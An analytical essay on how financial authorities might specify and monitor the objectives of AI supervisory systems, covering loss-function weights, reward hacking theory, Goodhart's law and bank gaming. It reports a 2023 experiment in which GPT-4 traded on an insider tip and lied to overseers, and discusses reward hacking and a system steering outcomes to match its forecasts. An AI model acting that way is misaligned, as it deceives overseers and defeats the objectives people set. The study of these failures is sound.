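Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, tested 89 possible warning signs of asset price booms that end badly, using data for 18 OECD countries from 1970 to 2007. They called a boom costly if economic growth over the next three years fell at least three percentage points short of its potential. They ranked the indicators with this loss function:

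L = θ × (share of pre-boom quarters without a warning) + (1 − θ) × (share of other quarters with a false alarm)

A pre-boom quarter is one followed within six quarters by the start of a costly boom. The weight θ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means the policymaker minds missed booms more. Alessi and Detken did not claim to know θ. They tried six values between 0.2 and 0.8, and the best indicator changed with the value. The results for three of these values, averaged over the 18 countries, are below, where a "gap" is a variable's distance from its trend.

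| θ | Best indicator | Pre-boom quarters with a warning | Other quarters with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Gap in the global money supply | 38% | 6% |
| 0.5 | Gap in global private credit | 82% | 32% |
| 0.8 | Gap in the country's real GDP | 99% | 63% |

No row dominates another. A central bank that switched from the first indicator to the third would raise its rate of false alarms tenfold, but an outsider who did not know its θ could not tell whether the switch was a mistake.

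Alessi and Detken thought that central bankers' θ was probably below 0.5, although the financial crisis might have raised it. They reasoned that a central bank that misses a boom can still soften the bust with low interest rates and emergency lending. If it ends a boom because of a false alarm, it faces public anger. Even after a correct warning, it may be criticized because nobody can see the bust it prevented.

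Betz, Oprică and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Distress in European Banks*, studied 546 European banks from 2000 to 2011. They counted state rescues and forced mergers as distress because outright failures were rare, but still found only 194 cases of distress in 26,852 quarterly observations. Their model was useful only to a policymaker who minded missing a distressed bank substantially more than raising a false alarm. They considered this reasonable, since a warning merely prompts a closer look at the bank, and an authority that finds nothing wrong loses no credibility. That holds as long as the review stays private, because a false alarm can become harmful if depositors hear of it.

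The example of the 1,000 banks shows why a model of rare events needs such unequal weights. If a missed case counted the same as a false alarm, flagging no banks would give a loss of 20, while the strict threshold would give a loss of 152. The strict threshold is better than flagging none only if *c* is above 9.8.

Part of the disagreement over which error matters more comes from the units. Alessi and Detken apply their weight to rates of error. Betz and colleagues use a method developed by one of their number, Peter Sarlin, that takes account of how rare distress is. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, give its loss function, in which *N* is the number of observations:

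L = μ × (missed cases ÷ N) + (1 − μ) × (false alarms ÷ N)

Here *c* is μ/(1 − μ). Converting θ to *c* also requires knowing how common failures are. In the example there are 49 sound banks for each failing one, so a θ of 0.5, which looks neutral, makes a missed failure count as much as 49 false alarms. A θ of 0.4, which seems to put more weight on avoiding false alarms, still makes it count as much as about 33.

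A fixed θ can also change an authority's policy without anyone deciding to change it. If 40 of the 1,000 banks were going to fail instead of 20, a θ of 0.5 would make a missed case count as much as only 24 false alarms. Doubling the number of weak banks would thus roughly halve the weight the system gives to finding each one. Sarlin and von Schweinitz conclude that θ should vary with the frequency of crises to keep the weight on an individual error the same.

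But Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, objected that Sarlin's approach is sensitive to small changes in the weight μ and hard to use for policy. In the example, raising *c* from 50 to 100 raises μ only from 0.980 to 0.990, so a change in the second decimal place can switch the system from the strict threshold to the loose one. An authority would do better to state *c* itself, because it does not depend on how many banks fail and a board can discuss it without a statistician.

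Sarlin and von Schweinitz also propose fixing the threshold in advance at a probability of 1 − μ, which is the rule *p* > 1/(1 + *w*) derived earlier. Researchers usually estimate a model first and then choose the threshold that would have given the smallest loss on past data. That threshold moves as new data arrive, even though the policymaker's preferences have not changed. In simulations and re-runs of two published crisis models, fixing the threshold improved predictions on average for data the models had not seen. It would also let a monitor treat any change in the threshold as a departure unless the authority had changed the weight. However, the rule requires unbiased probabilities, which the monitor would have to check separately.

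Developers can set a weight without realising it. In *Predicting Bank Distress in Europe*, a European Banking Authority staff paper, Malikkidou and Strohbach (2025) trained models to spot large banks that would come close to breaching their capital or liquidity requirements. Only 13.8% of their observations were cases of distress. They found that resampling, which changes the mix of distressed and healthy banks in the training data, made every type of model significantly better at identifying distress. But resampling can also change how much weight missed cases get relative to false alarms. If developers repeat the distressed cases until the two groups are equally large, and then flag any bank that scores above 50%, they treat one missed case as being as bad as about six false alarms (86.2 ÷ 13.8). The project's records would probably describe this as data preparation, and a monitor who read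 only the list of objectives would not find it.

### Human agents with several tasks

Danielsson and Uthemann treat an authority and its AI as a principal and an agent. In economics, a principal relies on an agent without being able to observe everything the agent does. Two results about human agents help explain what happens when the agent has several tasks.

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker who divides her effort between tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. If putting more effort into one task makes it harder for her to put effort into another, for instance because her hours are limited, a bonus for a task that is easier to measure draws effort away from the others. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging pupils' curiosity. The employer may do better to pay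 a fixed wage if the worker is willing to do a reasonable amount of every task without a bonus.

In *AI and financial stability*, a talk to a conference on banking supervision, Danielsson (2025) argues that such incentives do not work on AI, which does not care about going to jail or losing its bonus. He adds that AI needs clearer objectives than a person does, partly because it lacks context. Nobody can offer a program a bonus, but training has a comparable effect, because it adjusts the system to raise its score whether or not the system cares about anything. Holmström and Milgrom's result therefore applies to AI too wherever tasks compete for something scarce. A program's effort is rarely scarce, since it could read every file on every bank, but inspections are. If an authority can make 50 inspections and scores its system only on the failures it catches, a sound bank that mistreats its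 customers will get an inspection only by accident.

The fixed wage applies less well to AI, because it relies on the worker's willingness to do useful work without a bonus. A conventional model trained with no score learns nothing. A language model is more like such a worker, though the authority did not choose its habits.

In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole studied government agencies, where pay seldom depends on results. The officials in their model work hard to convince others, such as future employers, that they are talented. When an official has more tasks, results become a less reliable sign of talent, so he has less reason to work hard and his total effort falls. A vague mission can also weaken his incentive, because outsiders do not know which task he was trying to do well. The model therefore supports giving agencies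 few, clear missions.

A supervisory system has no career concerns, but if the company that sold it wants the authority to renew the contract, the company has most reason to improve whatever the authority can see. Regardless of anyone's motives, if a system has four objectives and its results are mixed, an observer learns little about how well it pursues any one of them.

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to be harder to manage than a human agent, because it has more ways to act unobserved and may use more complex strategies even for simple objectives. They offer no measurements to support this. However, the authority can rerun a copy of the software on the same 1,000 banks with a different instruction and compare the results, which it can't do with an official.

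### Inferring the objective from behaviour

A monitor who has no stated weights might try to infer them from the system's behaviour. Economists make similar attempts with public institutions. For example, *Reading between the lines* (Paloviita, Haavio and colleagues, 2020) uses text analysis to estimate the European Central Bank's loss function. In the 1,000-bank example, a system that chooses the strict threshold when it could have chosen the loose one appears to treat a missed case as no worse than 61.25 false alarms. If it had more thresholds to choose from, its choice would narrow the range further.

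Inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour requires strong assumptions. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. To choose among the possible rewards, Ng and Russell favoured small ones and those that made the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives. These preferences are sensible, but they are the researchers' assumptions and can't be derived from the behaviour.

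Ng and Russell assumed that the agent chose well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) dropped this assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. Any behaviour is then compatible with any objective, given suitable assumptions about the agent's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. These include the explanations that the agent wants exactly what it does and that it wants the opposite but fails every time.

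Suppose a system flags every bank whose true chance of failure is above 5%. If its estimates are accurate, this threshold implies that one missed case counts as much as 19 false alarms. But if it underestimates every risk by half, it estimates a true risk of 5% as 2.5%, and the same flags imply that a missed case counts as much as 39 false alarms. The flags are identical in both cases, so a monitor cannot tell from them which system it has. If the authority wanted a value of 19, the second system has two faults that cancel out, and a supplier that corrected only the estimates would make the flags worse.

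A monitor can avoid some of this guesswork by asking the developers for the loss function, the cut-off and the sampling method. These show what the developers rewarded but are weaker evidence of what the system learned, so the monitor would still have to compare the system's estimates with what later happened to the banks.

### Ways of ordering objectives

It is much easier to state an order of objectives in advance than to reconstruct one afterwards. An authority can state the order in several ways, each with a drawback.

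The simplest way to combine several objectives is to rank them. The authority might tell the system to miss as few failing banks as possible, and only then to avoid false alarms. Laws with primary and secondary objectives look much like this. Taken literally, the instruction leads the system to flag all 1,000 banks, because nothing else guarantees that it will miss none. The second objective matters only when two actions tie on the first. A human supervisor would never read the law that way, but a program needs a margin within which differences count as a tie. Whoever sets that margin must again decide how much of one objective to give up for the other.

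With a constraint, the authority limits one objective and lets the system pursue the other within that limit. If the system may flag no more than 200 banks, the strict threshold is allowed because it flags 162, but the loose one is not because it flags 411. The monitor can check this on the day the flags appear, without waiting two years to see which banks fail. For this reason alone, most authorities would probably want at least one constraint.

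The drawback of a fixed limit is that the system can raise 200 flags without penalty but cannot raise a 201st, however alarming the bank. In a year when 60 banks were close to failure, it would have to ignore more of them than usual. Constraints can also conflict. Neither the strict threshold nor the loose one satisfies both a limit of two missed cases and a limit of 200 false alarms, so the authority would have to decide which limit to relax.

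A language model may also violate a written constraint. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a 2023 experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn told GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, that insider trading was unacceptable. When they gave it an illegal stock tip, it traded on the tip and lied to its human overseers. One experiment on an old model can't establish how often this happens today, but an authority would be wise to enforce its most important limits with separate software that blocks the forbidden action.

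A single weight helps the monitor most. If *c* is 50, the loss is 397 for the strict threshold and 442 for the loose one, so she knows which is wrong and by how much. But the authority has to defend 50 to people who would have chosen 30 or 80, with little evidence to show them. It may also need different weights for large and small banks. Betz and colleagues take account of a bank's size when they weigh errors.

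A range is easier to agree on. If one board member thinks a missed case is worth 20 false alarms and another thinks it is worth 50, they don't have to settle the difference, because both values lead to the strict threshold. Alessi and Detken also found, in real data, that the best threshold for one indicator stayed the same over some ranges of θ and then jumped. An authority therefore needs to set θ precisely only near the jumps.

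If the range does include a jump, as 50 to 100 does, the authority can add a rule for choosing within it, such as minimizing the worst possible regret. If *c* turns out to be 100, the strict threshold costs 155 more than the loose one. If *c* is 50, the loose one costs 45 more than the strict one. The rule therefore selects the loose threshold, and the monitor can again check whether the AI used the right one. The rule is cautious, and its result depends heavily on the ends of the range, so anyone who wants more inspections has a reason to argue for a higher upper limit.

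Finally, the authority could give each objective to a separate system. Holmström and Milgrom suggested something like this for people, with easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. One system could look for weak banks while another estimated how much an inspection would disrupt each bank. The monitor could then judge each system against a single objective. But someone still has to combine the two systems' results. A supervisor who does this will apply her own weights, which may differ from her colleague's. If a third system does it, the authority must again check one system against several objectives, and it now has three systems to maintain. Danielsson and Uthemann foresee a similar difficulty for authorities that run several AI engines to avoid depending on one, since the engines' analyses may conflict.

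### Who may choose the weights

Some officials will object that such numbers are not theirs to choose. If *c* is too low, weak banks go unnoticed, and depositors, borrowers and perhaps taxpayers pay for the failures. If it is too high, sound banks and their customers pay for needless inspections. Deciding how to divide these costs is a political choice, and a legislature that required "safety and soundness" without giving a number did not clearly authorise supervisors to choose one. A published figure would also be easy to criticise. After a failure, newspapers would report that the authority had equated the bank's collapse with 50 unnecessary inspections.

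This is a good reason for officials not to choose the weight alone, but the weight should still be stated. Otherwise, whoever sets the threshold, perhaps at a software company, makes the political choice. Unstated weights do less harm among human supervisors, because they differ from one another and their managers can overrule them case by case. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that an authority might use a single AI engine for all its supervisory decisions; whatever weight that engine had would then apply to every bank at once.

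The authority could instead put the choice to ministers or the legislature, who are entitled to make it. It would calculate what different values of *c* imply and tell them that one end of the range means about 160 inspections and five missed failures, while the other means about 410 inspections and one missed failure. They could then set a range, which the authority would publish and its monitor would use. They may well refuse, since politicians can sometimes agree on a law only because its wording is vague. The authority could still limit the number of flags, which it can justify by the size of its staff, and its monitor could check the system against that limit and look for dominated actions. The monitor would have no grounds to object if the system moved along the frontier within the limit.

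## What happens when a measure stands in for the objective

After an authority has settled its weights, it still has to attach them to a measure, and the measure can fail in two ways. Suppose an authority wants banks to correct their weaknesses and rewards its system for every formal finding that supervisors close. The system might raise the count by steering supervisors towards trivial findings, or by recommending that they take a bank's word that it has fixed a problem. It would then score well on the measure and fail the objective. Or the system might not change at all, while banks learn that a tidy plan gets a finding closed and put their effort into the plan. The count of closures looks good in both cases, but the two problems need different remedies.

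### Objectives that leave something out

Nearly every measure omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies when an omission does harm. In its model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

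Their first theorem is that if the machine settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise one included in the objective, so it would not have settled.

In a hypothetical example, supervisors have 100 days a month to divide between closing findings and checking that earlier fixes still work. The value of each activity is the square root of the days they spend on it, so each extra day adds less than the one before. The authority lets its system allocate the days but rewards it only for the value of closing findings.

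| Days closing | Days checking | System's reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Over the first 40 days that the system moves, the reward and the true value rise together, so a pilot that ended there would look like a success. After that, the reward keeps rising while the true value falls, eventually to well below its starting value.

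The damage in the example is limited because checking can't fall below zero days. The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell deals with attributes that can fall much further. It assumes that any change to the world, taken far enough, leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This assumption holds, under some technical conditions, when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less and less relative to the resources it requires. The theorem then shows that a machine optimising a fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push welfare down to any given level, however low, or below it, provided that an attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough.

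This result is about a machine that optimises without limit. A system that ranks banks once a quarter, for a fixed number of inspections, can do much less harm. But the theorem holds whichever attributes the designers include, so choosing the measure carefully can only delay the problem.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the machine to change anything that is not in its objective. In the example, this would keep checking at 90 days, which would prevent the collapse but also the useful move to 50. The authority would also need to know what to protect, and designers who forgot to put an attribute in the objective will probably forget to protect it.

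The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. When supervisors spend ten days closing findings, one more day of closing adds about three times as much as one more day of checking, so the authority should reward closures. At 50 days the two add the same amount, and the authority should stop rewarding closures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions bring steady improvement if the system wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. If it may waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. If an authority reviewed its measure only once a year, its system might reach 100 days of closing long before the review.

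### When a measure is safe to optimise

Is there a measure that a system could pursue as hard as it liked without doing harm? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this question a precise form. They compare a true reward with a substitute for it, and call the pair *hackable* if some change of behaviour raises the substitute score and lowers the true one. If J₁ is the true score and J₂ the substitute, this means that there are two possible policies, π and π′, with

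J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A policy here is a full plan of what the system does in each situation. A substitute measure and the true objective form an *unhackable* pair if switching from one policy to another can never raise the score on the measure while worsening the result on the objective.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans three rooms, and their numbers also work for a system that closes findings. Suppose a bank has three open findings, and fixing them would prevent losses of £1 million, £1.5 million and £2 million. Counting closures is then a safe measure, because any two findings are worth at least £2.5 million, more than any single one, so a higher count never comes with a lower value. But if the largest finding is worth £3 million, closing the two small ones scores higher than closing the large one, even though together they are worth only £2.5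 million. Real findings differ in importance by far more than three to one, so a plain count of closures is almost certainly hackable.

Even the safe version fails when the system can choose plans with uncertain outcomes. Closing the £1 million finding for certain gives an average count of 1 and an average value of £1 million. Closing the £2 million finding with a probability of 90% gives an average count of 0.9 and an average value of £1.8 million. A system that maximises the average count would therefore choose the first plan, even though the second has a higher average value.

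Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If the system may choose among all policies, including random ones, a substitute is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is indifferent between all policies. The simplest case of the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the substitute never disagrees with the true reward. Then some plan is best on both and another is worst on both. Give these plans scores of 100 and 0.
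2. Take any other plan, and suppose it scores 60 on the substitute and 40 on the true reward.
3. The system could instead toss a coin between the best plan and the worst, which scores 50 on both on average.
4. The substitute prefers the plan to the coin (60 against 50), while the true reward prefers the coin (50 against 40). So they disagree after all.
5. The only escape is for every plan to have the same score on both scales, in which case the substitute is the true reward in different units.

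Limiting the system to a finite set of policies helps, but limiting it to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the substitute does not, because the theorem applies to those too. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is an unhackable substitute that neither copies the true reward nor gives every policy the same score. An authority could, for example, let its system choose only among 20 inspection plans that supervisors had approved. Someone would still have to judge which plan is really better in each of the 190 pairs, or at least in those where the measure scores the two plans differently.

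Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. A measure can fail it by undervaluing an excellent plan that the system would never have found, and a hackable measure will not necessarily lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. It requires the substitute to be correlated with the true reward under some existing way of working, and it defines hacking as optimising for the substitute and getting a lower true reward than under that way of working. If closures and true value were correlated under the old arrangement of 10 and 90 days, the system that ends at 100 and 0 is hacking, because its true value of 10.0 is lower than the earlier 12.6. This definition suits an authority because the natural comparison is with what its own supervisors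 achieved before. The authority would still need some evidence of true value that does not come from the measure, such as a careful second inspection of a sample of banks.

Experiments suggest that optimising an imperfect measure sometimes, but not always, undermines the objective. Skalse and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which Pan and others deliberately built imperfect rewards for several environments. Optimising these rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. Sometimes the true reward rose with the imperfect one at first, then suddenly collapsed. Because the researchers chose the flaws themselves, five in nine is not an estimate of how often an authority's measure would fail, but the sudden collapses are a reason to distrust a short pilot.

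Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, designers have to restrict the available policies or limit how hard the system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works on limiting optimisation. One proposal is the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the plans people would ordinarily make. This lowers the score but keeps the system close to normal practice. The random choice would be a problem in supervision, though, because a bank might reasonably ask why chance decided whether it was inspected.

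### Loopholes that nobody foresaw

Danielsson and Uthemann cite EURISKO, the wargame program that sank its own slowest ships, as an early case of reward hacking. Lenat, the program's creator, wrote that it had found no fundamental rules of fleet design, only anomalies and "unrealistic loopholes" in the rules. Each change to the rules left other loopholes for it to find. An authority that adds a prohibition each time its system does something absurd would have much the same problem.

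*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2019) describes a machine that is told to minimise f(x) when the true aim is to minimise f(x) + z. Whoever set the objective left out z because they were unaware of it or found it too complicated to spell out. The machine may then lower f(x) by raising z. For example, if f(x) is the cost of bank failures and z is the cost to sound businesses that cannot borrow, the machine could make f(x) very low by stopping almost all risky lending.

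People also leave z out of their objectives. Danielsson and colleagues give the example of the Federal Reserve, which during the Great Depression worried about inflation and moral hazard (the tendency to take more risk when others will bear the losses) and ignored deflation and failing banks. They argue that a human official who discovers z can add it to her objectives, with political checks on how she does so. That is true, but the Depression also shows that this can take a long time.

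Danielsson and Uthemann asked ChatGPT the EURISKO question, whether admirals may sink their own ships, and it gave a sensible answer. They point out that the case is well known and was probably in its training data. Recognising a famous loophole is therefore weak evidence that a model would avoid a new one.

They also warn that a system that makes forecasts, and has some control over what it forecasts, might change the outcome to match its forecast. Suppose an authority rewards its system for predicting bank failures correctly and lets it recommend restrictions on banks. Once the system has forecast that a bank will fail, it could improve its record by recommending restrictions harsh enough to frighten off the bank's customers. The authority can close this loophole by having one system make the forecasts and another, which gains nothing from their accuracy, recommend the restrictions.

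### When banks learn the measure

All of these failures could occur even if banks never changed their behaviour, but banks do change it. The best-known statement of this problem is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1974 lecture at the Reserve Bank of Australia, he observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

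The Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, is that people's decisions depend on the rules and policies around them, so a pattern in past data holds only while those policies last. His target was the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, when governments tried to buy lower unemployment with higher inflation, firms and workers changed how they set prices and wages, which led to inflation with no fall in unemployment.

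A supervisory system depends on the same kind of pattern. Imagine that 20 of 100 banks reported bad loans above 5% of their lending. Eight of those 20 failed within two years, as did two of the other 80. A system that flags banks above 5% would have caught eight of the ten failures. Now suppose that banks learn the threshold. In a similar group of 100, 12 of the 20 banks above 5%, including five of the eight that will fail, extend the repayment dates on some of their bad loans and report just under 5%. The system flags only the remaining eight banks, three of which fail, and misses seven failures instead of two.

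A monitor who examined only the flagged banks would hardly notice the change, because their failure rate has only fallen from 40% to 38%. To see it, the monitor would have to examine the banks that the system did not flag, whose failure rate has tripled.

Danielsson and Uthemann's historical example is bank capital before the 2008 crisis. Regulators judged a bank by its capital as a share of its assets, with each asset weighted by its estimated risk. A bank with £5 billion of capital and £100 billion of assets has a ratio of 10% if the average weight is 50%, and 20% if the average weight is 25%. A bank allowed to estimate the weights with its own models could therefore look twice as safe without raising more capital. Danielsson and Uthemann recall that the reported capital of institutions that ultimately failed showed no sign of trouble.

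They give no figures for this, and gaming is only one possible explanation. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2022), a fuller version of the 2019 paper with the same title, Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann note that risk weights are based on defaults, which are low in good times. An honest bank would therefore also have looked safe in 2006. Either way, a supervisory system would have learned to trust the ratio just before it stopped being informative.

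According to Danielsson and Uthemann, authorities have since moved away from banks' internal models and towards simple buffers. A simpler measure gives a bank fewer numbers to adjust, but it still affects behaviour. If a rule required the same capital for government bonds as for speculative property loans, a bank could earn more by switching from the bonds to the loans without changing its capital ratio.

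Danielsson and Uthemann say that firms' reactions are generally less of a problem for microprudential supervision than for macroprudential policy. They may be right about routine compliance, where a firm gains little from gaming a rule and the authority soon notices. Their claim is less convincing for measures that determine how much capital a bank needs or whether it gets inspected, yet they count much of the international agreement on bank capital as microprudential.

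They also suggest that AI could learn how firms react if its training data include enough past policy changes. The system in the example might learn that reported bad loans bunch just below any published limit, and treat 4.9% as suspicious. But no data can show how banks will respond to an untried policy, and banks can also learn how the system responds to them.

### A supervisor that always gives the same answer

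Human supervisors already face all of this, but Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann have argued in several papers that an AI supervisor would be easier to game than a human one, even if it made every individual decision better.

Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2017) point out in *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk* that the supervisor has to watch the whole financial system, while an attacker needs to find only one gap. Once one firm profits from the gap, competition pushes others to follow.

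Unpredictability can protect a commercial AI system, which can be opaque, change constantly and respond at random. Danielsson and colleagues argued in 2019 that an authority can do little of this, because its rules have to be transparent, fair and reasonably stable. Human supervisors are naturally less predictable, but Danielsson and colleagues thought nobody would accept a program that imitated this on purpose. In 2022 they softened this slightly, writing that programming random responses into a regulator could "raise thorny legal issues".

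An AI supervisor's speed makes the problem worse. In 2017 they welcomed the idea of a program that banks could query about compliance, which would help honest banks avoid mistakes. Two years later they noted that a supervisor that answers in seconds lets firms map its responses in great detail. If a bank knows that the system's threshold for bad loans lies somewhere between 0% and 10%, and can ask whether a hypothetical return would trigger a flag, it can find the threshold to within a hundredth of a percentage point in ten questions by halving the range each time. Putting those questions to a human supervisor at one a week would take ten weeks, and by then a colleague might have given a different answer.

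None of the papers measures whether firms game consistent supervisors more than inconsistent ones, so this argument rests on reasoning alone. Human unpredictability is also a poor defence. The state and federal examiners who rated the same American banks differently were not trying to be unpredictable, and the more lenient ones seem to have missed weak banks. An authority can also limit how many questions it answers, refuse hypothetical ones, or answer in terms of the rule without revealing the system's threshold. The argument still matters because consistency is one of the main attractions of an AI supervisor, and it makes each loophole work every time, for every bank.

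### Clear objectives and constructive ambiguity

Authorities have long protected themselves through *constructive ambiguity*, which is deliberate vagueness about what they want or how they will respond. Danielsson and colleagues call it a successful way to deal with moral hazard, since banks take fewer risks if they cannot count on a rescue. They add that an AI system with fixed objectives cannot be ambiguous and would give firms more visible trigger points around which to coordinate. If depositors knew that a bank would be flagged when its cash fell below a certain level, they might withdraw their money as its cash approached that level.

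Vagueness also leaves room for judgement. An examiner who has never had to define a weak bank can act on a new kind of weakness without waiting for a definition to change.

The case for clear public objectives is that others also need to read them. A court cannot decide whether an authority exceeded its mandate without knowing what the authority was trying to do. Legislators cannot object to weights they have not seen, and a monitor with no stated weights can fault only dominated actions. Publication also improves the text, as the American agencies found when public commenters pointed out the flaw in their draft definition of unsafe practices. Vague objectives can protect a lazy or biased supervisor just as well as a prudent one.

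The two sides are partly talking about different things. An authority can give its system an exact number but stay vague in public, so that banks are unsure what the number is. The authority therefore has to decide how much to publish, which allows an answer between the two positions.

### A public objective with a hidden threshold

The authority could publish the objective, the range of weights and the kinds of information its system uses, but withhold the exact threshold and the cases it tests the system on. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest something similar for testing private firms' AI, where designing the tasks to be ambiguous would make the tests harder to game.

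Hiding the test cases is easy to defend, because it keeps the supplier from tuning its system to them and no bank's rights depend on them. The authority should replace the cases regularly, since a supplier that sees its results after each round learns something about them.

*Legal certainty* is the principle that people should be able to find out what the law requires of them before they act. Whether a secret threshold violates this principle depends on what happens to a bank that crosses the threshold. If the system only chooses banks for inspection, a bank's duties are the same on either side of the threshold, so it can obey the law without knowing where the threshold is. If crossing the threshold brings a fine or a demand for more capital, the threshold is in effect a rule, and the authority should publish it or leave the decision to a supervisor who can give reasons. The difference is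 less sharp in practice, because inspections cost money and news of one can frighten depositors.

Another objection to keeping the threshold secret is that it is unfair to small banks. A group with ten supervised subsidiaries sees ten of the system's decisions each quarter, while a small independent bank sees one. The group will work out the threshold sooner, and can hire former supervisors to help. Secrecy therefore protects the authority mainly against the banks least able to game the threshold.

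The authority also cannot rely on the secret lasting. Danielsson and Uthemann expect authorities and banks to buy their analysis from the same few companies. A bank whose software contains the same model could run its own return through it and adjust the figures before filing. The authority would need a contract that stops the supplier from sharing the authority's settings with other customers, and preferably a second model from another supplier.

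Random inspections would help more than secrecy. In the example above, the system left 92 banks unflagged, of which 12 had manipulated their figures. If the authority inspected ten of the 92 at random, it would have about a 77% chance of picking at least one of the 12. It could publish the number of inspections and how it selects the banks. Every unflagged bank would face the same chance of inspection, which is easier to defend than a random penalty, although a bank selected three years in a row would probably complain.

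The inspections would also give the monitor evidence about the banks that the system ignored, where the gaming had hidden the failures. But on average, the ten inspections would reach fewer than one of the seven banks about to fail. An authority with few inspectors would be giving up some likely catches to learn whether its measure still works.

The authority has no reason to hide from its monitor the information it hides from banks. A court or a legislative committee could also see the threshold in private. But a bank that challenges an inspection would have to trust others who had seen the threshold on its behalf, and some courts may not accept that.

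## Objectives that change or are unknown until a crisis

An authority can hide its threshold from banks only if it knows where the threshold should be, and in a severe financial crisis it may not know. Danielsson and Uthemann think that authorities can define macroprudential objectives only in the abstract until a crisis begins. If so, nobody can give an AI system practical goals in advance, and a monitor has nothing precise to compare the system's actions with.

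### Why crisis goals are hard to write down

Danielsson and Uthemann trace every crisis to the same three weaknesses: heavy borrowing, the rush for safety when institutions fear for their survival, and opacity that makes them mistrust one another. But the details are new each time. In 2008 the main damage came through subprime mortgages inside complex securities, and the authorities did not learn which data mattered until afterwards. Danielsson and Uthemann consider such surprises almost axiomatic, because an authority that saw a crisis coming would have prevented it.

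That last step is too quick, since an authority may see trouble and still not act. The share price of Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that collapsed in March 2023, fell from 2012 onwards and never recovered from its plunge in 2021, according to Lindemann Law's *Recent case law on the CS/UBS emergency merger*. A shareholder who later sued the Swiss state complained that the government should have acted in autumn 2022, according to the Federal Supreme Court's press release (Bundesgericht, 2025). Crises also look more surprising than they are because, as Danielsson himself points out, nobody hears about the ones that authorities prevented. And a new cause doesn't always require a new goal. For example, a fire brigade knows that it must rescue people before property, even though it can't predict where the next fire will start.

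Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that authorities settle their goals during a crisis. An objective such as "prevent the failure of important banks" is easy to write in advance, but whoever carries it out has to decide who pays, using facts and interests that are visible only at the time. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) gives several reasons why nobody can predict how policymakers will react: policymakers value constructive ambiguity, senior officials change jobs, the law and politics will have changed, and policymakers themselves do not know what they will do until they see the circumstances. Only the last reason means that the objective does not yet exist.

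Political leaders then take over, because only they have the legitimacy to change the law or move large sums between groups. Danielsson and Uthemann describe ministers, central bankers, judges and the affected firms pooling confidential information and finding solutions that none of them had planned. This is a good reason not to let an AI system choose the goals, but a law can still name in advance the people who will choose them.

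Finally, the law may change. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the legal scholar Katharina Pistor, who found that when existing law blocks the most effective response to a crisis, politicians and courts accept its suspension. Switzerland has done something similar in four cases that Jauslin and Schinzel compare in *Verfassungsrechtliches Notrecht und spezialgesetzliche Krisenklauseln*. It used emergency law for the recapitalisation of the bank UBS in 2008, the Covid measures of 2020, the rescue package for the energy company Axpo in 2022 and the Credit Suisse takeover. But constitutions usually set conditions for emergency law, and a court may decide years later that a government did not meet them.

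Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that human officials face all these difficulties too, but suspect that the task will be harder for AI. An official who notices that her instructions no longer fit the situation can call the minister and take responsibility for what follows. An AI system might also detect the problem, but it has no authority to change its own mandate.

### Credit Suisse in March 2023

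On 15 March 2023, as customers and investors lost confidence in Credit Suisse, the Swiss National Bank and the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) announced that the bank still met its capital and liquidity requirements. The Swiss National Bank also offered Credit Suisse liquidity. According to cash.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader*, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, issued an emergency ordinance the next day to allow further loans. On Sunday 19 March, the authorities announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse, and the Federal Council amended the ordinance.

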